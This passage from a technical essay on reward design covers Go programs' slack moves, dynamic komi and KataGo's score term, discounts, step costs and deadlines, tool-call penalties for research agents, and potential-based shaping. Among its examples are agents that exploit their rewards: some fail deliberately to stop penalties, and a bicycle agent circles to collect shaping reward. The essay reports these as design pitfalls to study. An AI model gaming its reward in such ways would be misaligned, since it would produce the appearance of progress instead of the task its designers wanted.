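for B. A program that maximises the average score plays B and loses nine games out of ten. Real positions can show the same conflict in a milder form. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020), which studies the score estimates of neural-network programs, notes that a player can have a positive average score and still have less than a 50% chance of winning.

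The score also makes training less stable, as Morandin and colleagues argue, because a difference of one point may change the winner.

*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) points out that human players judge positions by points, and asks why a program could not learn to win by maximising its score. But strong players also use the score to decide how much risk to take, and one who is half a point ahead at the end will refuse a gamble like move B. A reward equal to the score has no jump at zero, where a loss becomes a win.

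The remedies that Go programmers adopted therefore keep the win as the main goal and give points a limited role.

### Dynamic komi

One remedy is to give the opponent extra komi during the program's search, which moves the program back to the steep part of the win-probability curve. If the program leads by 20 points, the search can give the opponent 19 extra points, while the game itself is still scored with the real komi. A two-point mistake then turns a 1-point lead into a 1-point deficit in the search and lowers the estimated win probability by 0.245 instead of 0.00008.

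A match between SAI and Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, shows the effect with real komi. SAI maximised only its chance of winning, and won the first game by 2.5 points. Its evaluations suggest that it had been playing slack moves since move 20. After each SAI win, its handicap increased by two points. It won with handicaps of two and four points, lost with six, then switched colours and won with six. Five games are a small sample, but they suggest that the 2.5-point margin understated the difference in strength.

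In Pachi, Baudiš automated the adjustment. The most successful method watches the program's estimated win rate during the search:

1. If the win rate rises above 50%, Pachi gives the opponent one more point of imaginary komi.
2. If the win rate falls below 45%, Pachi takes one point back.
3. If the win rate falls below 45% while the opponent has extra komi, Pachi records that amount and never raises the komi to it again.

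Without the third rule, Pachi would late in the game keep switching between a komi at which it wins easily and one at which it loses. For the first 20 moves, Pachi uses a simpler formula based on the number of extra stones the weaker player received at the start.

This version won 54.2% of games against an unmodified copy of Pachi with 3.6 minutes of thinking time and 59.4% with 20 minutes, each with a margin of error of a little over 3 percentage points. Pachi's win rate against a different program, GNU Go, rose only from 27.3% to 29%, which is within the margin of error. Baudiš warns that games between two versions of one program often exaggerate an improvement. A second method, which set the komi from the average score of the playouts, won only 46% of games against the unmodified copy.

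These results also count against the idea that slack moves are a form of caution. If giving up points had made Pachi's wins safer, a version that tried to keep them should have lost more games.

### A small bonus for points

Pachi also uses the score as a tie-breaker, a technique that Baudiš credits to Fuego, another Go program. Each playout gets the value

$$v = 0.92\,w + 0.04 + 0.04\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{x}{40},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

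where $w$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $x$ is the final margin. A win is worth between 0.96 and 1, and a loss between 0 and 0.04. Within each band a point is worth 0.001, and points beyond a margin of 40 add nothing.

A drop from +20 to +18 now lowers the reward by about 0.002. If final scores scatter as much as the sigmoid implies, fewer than 200 playouts per move are enough to detect the drop, compared with 111,000 before. The program no longer favors move B from the earlier example, because that move's huge wins are worth at most 0.04 more than narrow ones.

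KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, applies a similar idea to neural networks. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the quantity that its search maximises as the expected value of

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, $b$ is the width of the board, normally 19, and $c$ sets the weight of the score. Wu used $c = 0.5$ for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search, KataGo sets $x_0$ to the final score its network predicts.

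This re-centring keeps the program off the flat part of the curve, much as dynamic komi does. If KataGo's expected winning margin is 20 points, the arctangent is steepest at 20. With $c = 0.4$, a drop to 18 points lowers the score term by about 0.027, if we ignore the uncertainty in the final score. The same drop lowers the win term, on the sigmoid with $\beta = 0.5$, by only 0.00016.

The arctangent also discourages gambling. A gain of 50 points over the expected score adds about 0.31, less than half of what it would add if every point counted as much as the first. A program with a bonus like this can still lose some games it would otherwise have won, and the bonus's weight limits how many.

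Wu introduced the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps. The term also helps in training, because KataGo plays its training games to the end without resigning, and the score term lets it still learn from positions where the winner is clear.

Wu's experiments give only weak evidence of the term's effect on strength, because none of them removed the score from the search's goal. Wu retrained KataGo with single components removed, and removing the predictions of the score and of who would own each intersection lowered its rating after two days from 1,329 to 1,139 Elo. But those predictions are extra training targets that help the network learn which part of the board it misjudged, so they would help even a program that maximized only its chance of winning.

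Both programs need someone to choose a weight for the score. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) proposes a version of AlphaZero that needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes, so a designer can rank bigger wins above smaller ones without deciding how much each point is worth.

### SAI's shifted evaluation

For each position, SAI's network outputs $\beta$ and the expected score difference on the board, which together give the whole curve of winning chance against komi. A finished game shows only who won at one komi, so Morandin and colleagues also trained the network on games that start from a position in the middle of an earlier game, with the komi changed so that the network predicts an even chance of winning for each side.

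During play, SAI can average its chance of winning over a range of imaginary handicaps. Two parameters between 0 and 1 set the range, $\lambda$ for the far end and $\mu$ for the near end. At $\lambda = \mu = 0$, SAI uses the real komi alone and tries only to win. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, the range runs from the real komi to the handicap that would make the game even, so a lead of 20 points gives a range of 0 to 20. With $\beta = 0.5$, if the lead then falls to 18 points, the average over that range drops from 0.931 to 0.869. This loss of 0.062 is about 800 times the loss at the real komi. At $\lambda = \mu = 1$, SAI always treats the game as even and tries to gain every point it can.

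SAI fixes the range before it looks ahead. If it chose a new range for each future position, a blunder would also reduce the handicap, and SAI would underestimate the damage.

Morandin and colleagues measured what SAI gave up to gain the extra points on a 9×9 board. Three strong SAI networks each played 200 games per setting as White against a much weaker network. The last two rows of the table show versions that shifted the evaluation only when the estimated chance of winning was above 50%.

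| Setting | Games won | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$, $\mu = 0$ | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0$ | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 1$ | 80.8% | 31.2 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0$, only when ahead | 95.5% | 23.5 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$, only when ahead | 90.7% | 36.2 |

The mildest shift in the table more than doubles the margin against a weak opponent, with almost no drop in win rate. Shifting lowers the win rate much more against an equal opponent. The same networks won 30.0% of games as Black against unshifted copies of themselves, but 11.5% with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, and 0.5% with $\lambda = \mu = 1$.

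The collapse to 0.5% probably happened because Black starts half a point behind and doesn't take the risks needed to recover it. SAI estimates that a komi of 7 would be fair on this board, but the komi was 7.5. A program that evaluates every position as even has no incentive to take risks for that half point, so it loses by half a point. When SAI used the shift with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$ only when its estimated chance of winning was above 70%, Black won 32.0% of games, about as many as without the shift, and its winning margin was 3.4 points higher.

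### Forty games under human eyes

To check that the extra points came from fewer slack moves, Morandin and colleagues asked two strong amateurs to judge 40 games. The researchers randomly chose 20 wins by Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, and 20 by SAI with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$. Both programs had played White against the same weak SAI network. The researchers shuffled the games and removed the names. The judges worked separately, estimated the final scores and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner.

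Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no suboptimal move in 11 of Leela Zero's 20 games and 18 of SAI's 20. Both differences are statistically significant. In the 32 games whose scores both judges considered reliable, the average margins were 6.0 and 15.0. However, Leela Zero won all 200 of its games, while SAI won 194 of 200.

The sample covers only 20 games per program, with one weak opponent, one colour and a small board, and it leaves out SAI's six losses, where trying for more points may have hurt it. Strong amateurs may also miss errors by programs that play better than they do. More importantly, Leela Zero and SAI have different networks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the shifted evaluation. The larger experiment handles this better because it changes only the evaluation. Its unshifted networks won by 7.5 points on average, close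 to Leela Zero's 6.3, and the same networks won by 16.6 with the shift. The evaluation, rather than some other feature of SAI, therefore probably accounts for most of the difference in margin.

### KataGo against perfect play

Researchers can solve some Go endgames exactly. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used textbook puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small, separate regions, so a solver can analyse each region and combine the results. In every original puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

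Husna and Müller created more positions by playing out nine of the puzzles perfectly, and had KataGo play from them against the solver. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of these games. In a second set of easier endgames, it kept every win.

Husna and Müller also compared winning moves with the move that has the best incentive, a measure of how much a move improves the position. In 345 positions from the easier set, KataGo's strong network with a short search always chose a winning move, but chose the one with the best incentive only 73.8% of the time. They suggest that KataGo focuses on finding any win and doesn't learn small differences between moves. If so, the score term in KataGo's goal has reduced saturation without removing it. But a move with a lower incentive doesn't necessarily lose a point by the end of the game, and Husna and Müller say their experiments weren't detailed enough to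 explain the result.

Other errors were plain misjudgements. In one puzzle, KataGo gave the only winning move less than a 40% chance of winning, and after 25,600 search steps it was devoting almost all its effort to a losing move. Longer searches did not always help. As the search grew from 100 to 102,400 steps, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell.

Slack moves can become dangerous because they can shrink a comfortable lead to half a point, and then one small mistake in the endgame loses the game. KataGo lost about one in eleven such games in these puzzles. The puzzles are unusually hard and the solver never errs, so the risk in an ordinary game is presumably much lower. A ten-point lead would have removed almost all of that risk.

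## Making time count: discounts, step costs and deadlines

KataGo's score term puts a price on points, and a designer who wants quick wins can put a price on time in much the same way. A discount factor below 1 shrinks the final reward with every step of delay, a step cost subtracts a fixed amount for every step, and a time limit cancels any win that comes too late. If an episode ends after $T$ steps with a terminal reward $R$, the three returns are

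$$\gamma^{T-1}R, \qquad R-cT, \qquad \begin{cases} R & \text{if } T\le L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the step cost and $L$ is the limit.

Each formula values time differently. Under a discount, each step of delay reduces the reward still to come by a fixed fraction, so a failed run returns 0 whether it lasts 10 steps or 1,000. Under a step cost, the agent loses reward for every step, even in a failed run, just as an electricity bill grows whether or not the run succeeds. Under a time limit, the agent gets the same reward for finishing at any time before the deadline and nothing for finishing after it. If a loss is worth −1, a discount gives an agent that is about to lose a reason to hold out, much like Samuel's reduction per ply, while a step cost gives it a reason to lose quickly.

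A discount can also represent the risk that something will stop the agent before it collects its reward. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, interprets a discount factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance of never reaching the next step, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that a constant discount rate doesn't match the preferences measured in people and animals.

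### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose a robot can take route A, which succeeds 95% of the time and takes 10 steps, or route B, which succeeds 99% of the time and takes 100 steps. Failed runs last as long as successful ones, and success earns a reward of 1. If time doesn't count, the expected reward is 0.95 for A and 0.99 for B, so the robot takes B.

With a discount, the routes tie when

$$0.95\,\gamma^{9} = 0.99\,\gamma^{99}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma = \left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{1/90} \approx 0.99954.$$

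Below that value the robot switches to A. With a step cost, the tie comes when

$$0.95 - 10c = 0.99 - 100c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{0.04}{90} \approx 0.00044,$$

and any higher cost makes A better. A time limit of less than 100 steps makes B worthless, and a limit of 100 or more leaves B ahead. If the length of route B varied from run to run, the robot would switch to A once more than about 4% of B's successes came too late.

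Route A saves 90 steps per run but fails four more times per 100 runs than B. That may be a good trade for a vacuum cleaner but a bad one for a robot that carries blood samples. Any penalty for taking longer determines which route scores higher, whether or not the designer has thought about the trade. The last column of the table shows how often a 10-step route must succeed to be as good as B.

| Price on time | Value of A | Value of B | Success rate at which a 10-step route matches B |
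|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.990 | 99.0% |
| $\gamma = 0.9999$ | 0.949 | 0.980 | 98.1% |
| $\gamma = 0.999$ | 0.941 | 0.897 | 90.5% |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.868 | 0.366 | 40.1% |
| $c = 0.0001$ | 0.949 | 0.980 | 98.1% |
| $c = 0.001$ | 0.940 | 0.890 | 90.0% |
| $c = 0.01$ | 0.850 | −0.010 | 9.0% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, the robot would give up a nearly certain success for a quick attempt that fails almost 60% of the time. Step costs are easier to interpret. At $c = 0.001$, one percentage point of success probability is worth ten steps, and a designer can at least judge whether that tradeoff is reasonable.

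*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies a similar check to published rewards for self-driving cars. It finds the mix of successful trips and crashes that has the same return as leaving the car parked. Under one reward function, driving had a higher return than parking whenever there was more than one successful trip for every three crashes. On a 1 km path, with each crash halfway along, the break-even point is a crash about every 0.83 km. Presumably nobody intended this, and it is hard to see from the reward's individual terms.

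### When failing early pays

An agent with a step cost loses reward on every step until the episode ends, so it may do best to end the episode by failing. Suppose route A is closed and the robot can either take route B or drive into a pit on its first step. The pit returns $-c$ and route B returns $0.99-100c$, so the pit is better whenever $c$ exceeds 0.01. In general, a task that takes $n$ steps and succeeds with probability $p$ is not worth attempting if $c$ is greater than $p/(n-1)$. A step cost that works well on short training tasks can therefore make the robot give up on longer ones.

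A penalty for failure raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. If failure earns −1 instead of 0, the threshold for route B doubles to 0.02. Discounting a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure avoids the problem, because giving up returns 0 and any chance of success returns more.

Gao shows the whole range of behaviour in a three-by-four grid with one square walled off. One exit is worth +1 and the other −1. The robot moves as intended 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. There is no discount, and only the step cost changes.

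| Step cost | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risk of reaching the −1 exit, even if that means driving into a wall until the robot slips sideways |
| 0.04 | Prefer the longer, safer way round, and accept a small risk |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest way to the +1 exit, despite the danger of slipping into the other |
| Above 1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even the −1 exit |

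If each step instead earns a positive reward, the robot avoids both exits and stays in the grid forever. The sign of the reward matters because the robot controls how long the episode lasts. If every episode had the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward would add the same total to every policy's return and would not change which policy is best.

This effect also causes trouble in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that common methods implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. If the inferred rewards are all negative, the agent has an incentive to end the episode, whatever the outcome, and if they are all positive, it may collect them without attempting the task. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this bias with two versions of a three-state task, and an algorithm with a built-in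 bias passes one and fails the other. The agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode by leaving for the third. The best policy is to leave at once in the version where every reward is −1, and never to leave in the version where every reward is +1.

The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents in some simple environments learned to complete the task from a constant negative reward, which contained no information from the demonstrations, because completing the task stopped the penalties. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a version of this result for an idealised agent. Shifting the agent's rewards below zero makes it seek its own death instead of avoiding it, because death still counts as zero reward.

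### Discounts that are too heavy or too light

Heavy discounting makes distant goals nearly worthless. At $\gamma = 0.9$, route B is worth about 0.00003, so the robot would choose an immediate reward of 0.0001 over a route that almost always succeeds. As a rule of thumb, an agent plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) warns that the best policy under a small discount factor can be very poor when the real objective lies far ahead.

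The robot stays on route B only if $\gamma$ is above 0.99954, but a discount factor this close to 1 brings back the problem of saturation. One wasted step then reduces the value of the win by less than 0.05%, which a value network with errors of 0.001 can't reliably detect. A step cost below 0.00044 has the same weakness. So a time penalty small enough to keep the robot on the safer route may be too small to stop it from wasting steps there. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* mentions these shrinking gaps between action values as one possible reason why problems with large discount factors are harder to solve.

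Leela's moves-left bonus partly avoids this dilemma because it applies only when the program is almost certain of winning. The bonus can therefore be fairly large without affecting decisions while the result is still open.

### Discounts chosen for stable training

Discounting is often used to make learning work better, not to express a view about time. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents with neural networks generally perform much more stably with a discount factor below 1, even when the objective includes no discounting. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) explain part of this benefit in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*. They show that, for several standard learning methods, lowering $\gamma$ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages fitting noise. This can help when data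 are scarce, though how much depends on the data.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports a trade-off in choosing the discount factor for an agent that adjusted an optimisation algorithm's settings while the algorithm ran. Larger discount factors made it easier to plan far ahead but made learning less stable. With the best-performing form of reward, the agent learned a good policy fastest at the default discount factor of 0.99.

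A discount that is harmless in one task can change the policy in another. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses $\gamma = 0.999$ in a small grid to keep calculations from looping endlessly. This was expected to have a negligible effect on good policies, since they finish quickly. In the two-route example, the same discount makes the robot take route A, which lowers its success rate by four percentage points. A designer who needs a discount for stability can check for this effect by training at several values of $\gamma$ and recording success rates and episode lengths separately.

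### Deadlines the agent cannot see

A time limit gives the agent no reason to finish earlier than the deadline. It also makes the best action depend on how much time is left, which many agents can't observe. On route B, a square 40 steps from the goal is almost a sure win with 60 steps left and worthless with 30. An agent that can't observe the time left treats both cases as the same state and learns a value between the two.

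*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the harm of not knowing the remaining time in a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that knows the remaining time goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is. An agent without that information always sets off, even when it can't arrive. It learns each square's value partly from the estimate for the next square, so even squares too far from a goal to reach it in time gain value from it. According to the paper's formula, a square four moves from the larger goal gets a value of about 12, although the agent can't reach that goal from there in three steps.

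Knowing the time also lets an agent vary how much risk it takes. In another of their examples, a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from an exit. Waiting moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but causes a crash with probability 0.1. With plenty of time, the car should wait. With only nine steps left, it must advance on every step to reach the exit, and the probability of that is about 0.2% if it always waits and 13% if it always overtakes. An agent that knows the remaining time learns to overtake as the deadline approaches. An agent that doesn't know it can only learn a fixed mixture of the two actions for each place in the queue. A designer who sets a deadline should therefore expect an agent that knows about it to take more risks near the end.

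The right correction depends on why the limit exists. If the deadline is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's input. This improved performance and stability across 19 simulated control tasks, many of them involving robots. The difference was clearest at $\gamma = 1$, where agents not given the remaining time often got drastically worse during training. A one-legged robot given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance.

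If the limit exists only to restart training at convenient intervals, the agent should not treat it as a real ending. The learning algorithm can then add the estimated value of the last state instead of zero. With this change, the one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million. For the maze robot, however, the correction also removes some incentive to escape quickly, because the cutoff no longer counts as failure. A designer who unknowingly relied on the cutoff will then need another way to reward speed.

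### Pricing the turns of a research agent

Language models that search the web or run programs face the same choice between stopping and taking another step, and each step costs money. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, applied a discount to an agent that answers difficult questions over many rounds. In each round it updates a running report and then searches, opens a page, runs code or gives its answer. A correct answer earns $R = 1$ and a wrong one earns 0. Round $t$ of a run with $T$ rounds receives

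$$r_t = \gamma^{T-t}R, \qquad \gamma = 0.995.$$

If the agent answers correctly after 5 rounds, its third round earns 0.990. If it needs 20 rounds, its third round earns 0.918.

Chen and colleagues compared this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the discount. The average number of rounds fell from 19.13 to 18.04, or 5.7%, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose slightly, from 48.3% to 49.1%. Most of that rise came from Xbench-DeepSearch, where accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.0%. On BrowseComp, which requires the longest searches, accuracy fell from 38.3% to 37.3%, and on its Chinese counterpart from 45.6% to 45.2%. One would expect a discount to reduce accuracy on long searches, but Chen and colleagues report no margins of error for the comparison, and differences this small may be noise. The evidence supports a modest reduction in rounds at about the same accuracy.

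Before reinforcement learning, the agent used 16.45 rounds and had an average accuracy of 45.5%. Reinforcement learning made its searches longer and more successful, and the discount cut the added length by about 40%.

The small effect is unsurprising because Chen and colleagues capped training runs at 32 rounds, where the discount removes at most 14% of a reward. But $\gamma$ only partly determines how strongly training favours short runs. The training algorithm, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, scores each reward relative to its group, which here contains every round of every attempt at a question. If every attempt is correct, only the discount makes the rewards differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences. For such questions, $\gamma = 0.999$ would favour short runs about as strongly as 0.995. The exchange rate in the two-route example therefore can't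 be calculated from $\gamma$ alone here.

Work from 2026 more often penalizes tool calls explicitly. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a model to plan how to make a molecule from available building blocks. A complete plan earns 1, minus 0.02 for each call to a chemistry model beyond the twentieth, and a failure earns −1. Since success and failure are 2 points apart, one extra call reduces the expected reward about as much as lowering the chance of success by one percentage point. The penalty applies only to successful runs, so failing early earns no more than failing late, and a run without any valid tool call earns −1.5. The penalty stops growing at 0.3, so the agent again has no incentive to avoid calls after the thirty-fifth.

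Penalizing tool calls too heavily can teach an agent not to use its tools at all. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may have this effect, because the agent stops exploring before it learns when a tool is useful. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse in a 27-billion-parameter model trained with an existing method, OTC-PO. OTC-PO compares each run with the shortest correct run in its group, so the standard tightens as the agent makes fewer calls. After 300 training steps, the model was making 0.01 calls per question.

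Other designs try to estimate how much searching a question needs. *AutoSearch* (2026) has the agent attempt an answer after every search and treats the first correct attempt as the right place to stop. *SearchArt* (2026) rewards a range of lengths, since stopping too soon also hurts accuracy. *CRISP* (2026) rewards efficiency only when the answer is correct.

Ye and colleagues set a budget of calls for each training question in advance and measure usage relative to that budget, so an extra call lowers the reward less on a harder question. They multiply the reward for the answer by an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and they keep partial credit for failed runs low enough that no failure can outscore a success. A tag in the prompt selects low or high effort. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, their 9-billion-parameter model originally answered 40.2% correctly with 8.26 calls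 per question. After training, it answered 39.8% correctly with 3.42 calls at low effort, and 43.8% with 4.44 calls at high effort.

Over half of the reduction in calls at low effort came from runs that had previously used all 20 permitted calls, almost always ending in wrong answers. This helps explain how the model made so many fewer calls with so little loss of accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty on calls, though, because the original model had no reinforcement learning on these tasks and Ye and colleagues did not train a version rewarded only for correct answers.

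The savings were more harmful on four other benchmarks, where most questions need only two pieces of information and there is less waste to remove. The 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on all four at both effort levels. On 2Wiki, for example, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort.

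## Potential-based shaping: faster learning without a new goal

A discount or a penalty for each tool call changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Designers also add rewards to help an agent find a reward it would otherwise hardly ever reach. Both practices are called reward shaping, which means adding rewards during an episode to those the task already gives. In the maze, a designer might add a bonus for each step towards the exit because the robot almost never gets out, or because it always gets out but takes too long.

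Potential-based shaping, the standard technique, suits the first designer, who wants faster learning on the same task, but not the second, who wants a different task. The proof that it is safe also shows why it cannot make a robot prefer quick escapes.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer chooses a potential, a function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, usually a higher one for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task's own reward plus

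$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor used in the return. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The potential can be any function of the state, even a badly misleading one.

To see why, take an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

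$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so every potential between the first and the last cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from that state by the same amount. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best.

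For example, a robot stands three steps from an exit, the potential is minus its distance from the exit, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The table shows the discounted shaping reward at each step for a robot that walks straight out and for one that first waits a step.

| Step | Walks straight out | Waits once, then walks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 1.080 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.891 |
| 4 | – | 0.729 |
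| Total | 3.000 | 3.000 |

The robot gets a positive reward for standing still but gains nothing overall, because standing still delays its later shaping rewards by a step. Similarly, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that single steps around a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

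The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is harmless only if the agent's actions can't affect it. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The agent earns nothing for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, so it should choose the second. If the designer gives them potentials of 1,000 and 10, the agent earns $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second, so it prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

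Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in any state where an episode stops. This includes a state where a time limit cuts the episode off, even if the same state has a non-zero potential when the agent passes through it. With no discount, giving all final states the same potential would also work, because it adds the same constant to every finished episode.

The leftover term is an extra terminal reward, so a designer who forgets the condition changes the task, perhaps without noticing. Someone who wants to change the task could do so by setting the final potentials on purpose, but it would be clearer to specify the new terminal reward explicitly.

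### Why a tie survives

Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the gap between two policies doesn't change and tied policies stay tied. If a slack move in Go lowers the chance of winning by 0.00008, it lowers the shaped return by the same 0.00008.

In the press-or-wait example with $\gamma = 1$, shaping makes the two choices worth

$$Q(\text{press}) = 1 + 0 - \Phi(s) = 1-\Phi(s),$$

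$$Q(\text{wait}) = \big[\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)\big] + \big[1-\Phi(s)\big] = 1-\Phi(s),$$

if the agent presses on the next step. No choice of $\Phi$ separates them.

Writing a step penalty as a potential gives the robot no extra reason to escape sooner. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the potential is 1 everywhere except at the exit, where it is 0. Each ordinary step then has a shaping reward of $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, like a step penalty, but the step into the exit has a shaping reward of −1. A robot that escapes later collects more of the small penalties, but its −1 is discounted more. These two effects cancel exactly, so the total discounted shaping reward is −1 however long the robot takes.

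Letting the potential depend on time doesn't help either. With no discount and a potential of $-ct$ after $t$ steps, the robot loses $c$ in reward on every step until the last, which gives back everything it lost. To keep the penalty, the designer must stop the last step from cancelling it, which breaks Grześ's condition.

Without discounting, shaping can change which policy is best if an episode never ends. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, states the assumption that every policy eventually reaches an end when $\gamma = 1$. Waiting forever violates it. An agent that never presses receives a shaping reward of zero on every step, and its starting potential is never subtracted from its total. If $\Phi(s) = 2$, pressing is worth −1 and never pressing is worth 0, so shaping has made the useless policy the better one. A time limit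 that counts as a real ending, with zero potential, fixes this because the agent that waits until the limit gets −2.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state, and the designer knows nothing more about the task, then only the potential form guarantees that the optimal policies remain optimal. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe.) A reward outside the potential form may therefore change which policies are optimal. That is a risk for a designer who only wants to speed up learning, but it could help one who wants the robot to escape quickly.

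### Shaping as a different starting estimate

Shaping can still influence which of several tied policies the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learning agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose initial estimate for every action in state $s$ is higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided the choice depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state, as it does under the greedy policy and the usual exploration methods.

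Suppose a robot with $\gamma = 1$ stands at a fork. The left corridor reaches the exit after one square and the right corridor after ten, and either route earns a reward of 1. The designer gives the square on the left a potential of 0.5 and every other square 0. If all estimates start at zero and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, the first step to the left raises the estimate for "left" to 0.25, while "right" stays at 0. The robot now prefers left, soon finds the exit there, and may never learn that the right corridor earns the same reward.

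The robot has learned to take the short route even though the reward is the same for both routes. A potential of 0.5 on the right-hand side would have made it favour the long route in the same way. The preference also disappears if the robot keeps exploring, because its estimate for "right" then climbs towards 1 as well and the tie returns. A designer who adds a distance potential and sees the robot hurry may therefore wrongly conclude that the reward now includes speed.

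The equivalence also explains how shaping speeds up learning, since a good potential gives the agent a head start. Wiewiora notes that in goal-reaching tasks, an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, estimates that are too high reduce this to polynomial time. For small problems, he advises setting the initial estimates directly and leaving out the shaping rewards. Setting them directly is harder with many or continuous states, where shaping may still be useful.

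According to Klassen's slides, the optimal value function is an especially good potential. The shaped task then has an optimal value of zero everywhere, which makes the task easy to learn. Ng and colleagues tried an approximation of this function in a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and a move went as intended 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected remaining reward. They report in their abstract that potentials of this kind substantially reduce learning time.

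This recipe doesn't help the undiscounted maze robot. Its optimal value is 1 in every square, so the ideal potential is constant. The shaping reward is therefore zero until the robot reaches the exit, where it is −1. This cancels the reward for escaping, so the robot has no reward to learn from.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

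Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre gained towards a distant goal and 0 for each metre lost. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and 60 metres further away on the other, so it returns to its starting point with a total reward of 60. If the reward were instead −1 for each metre lost, as it would be with an undiscounted potential equal to the negative of the distance to the goal, the total for the lap would be 0.

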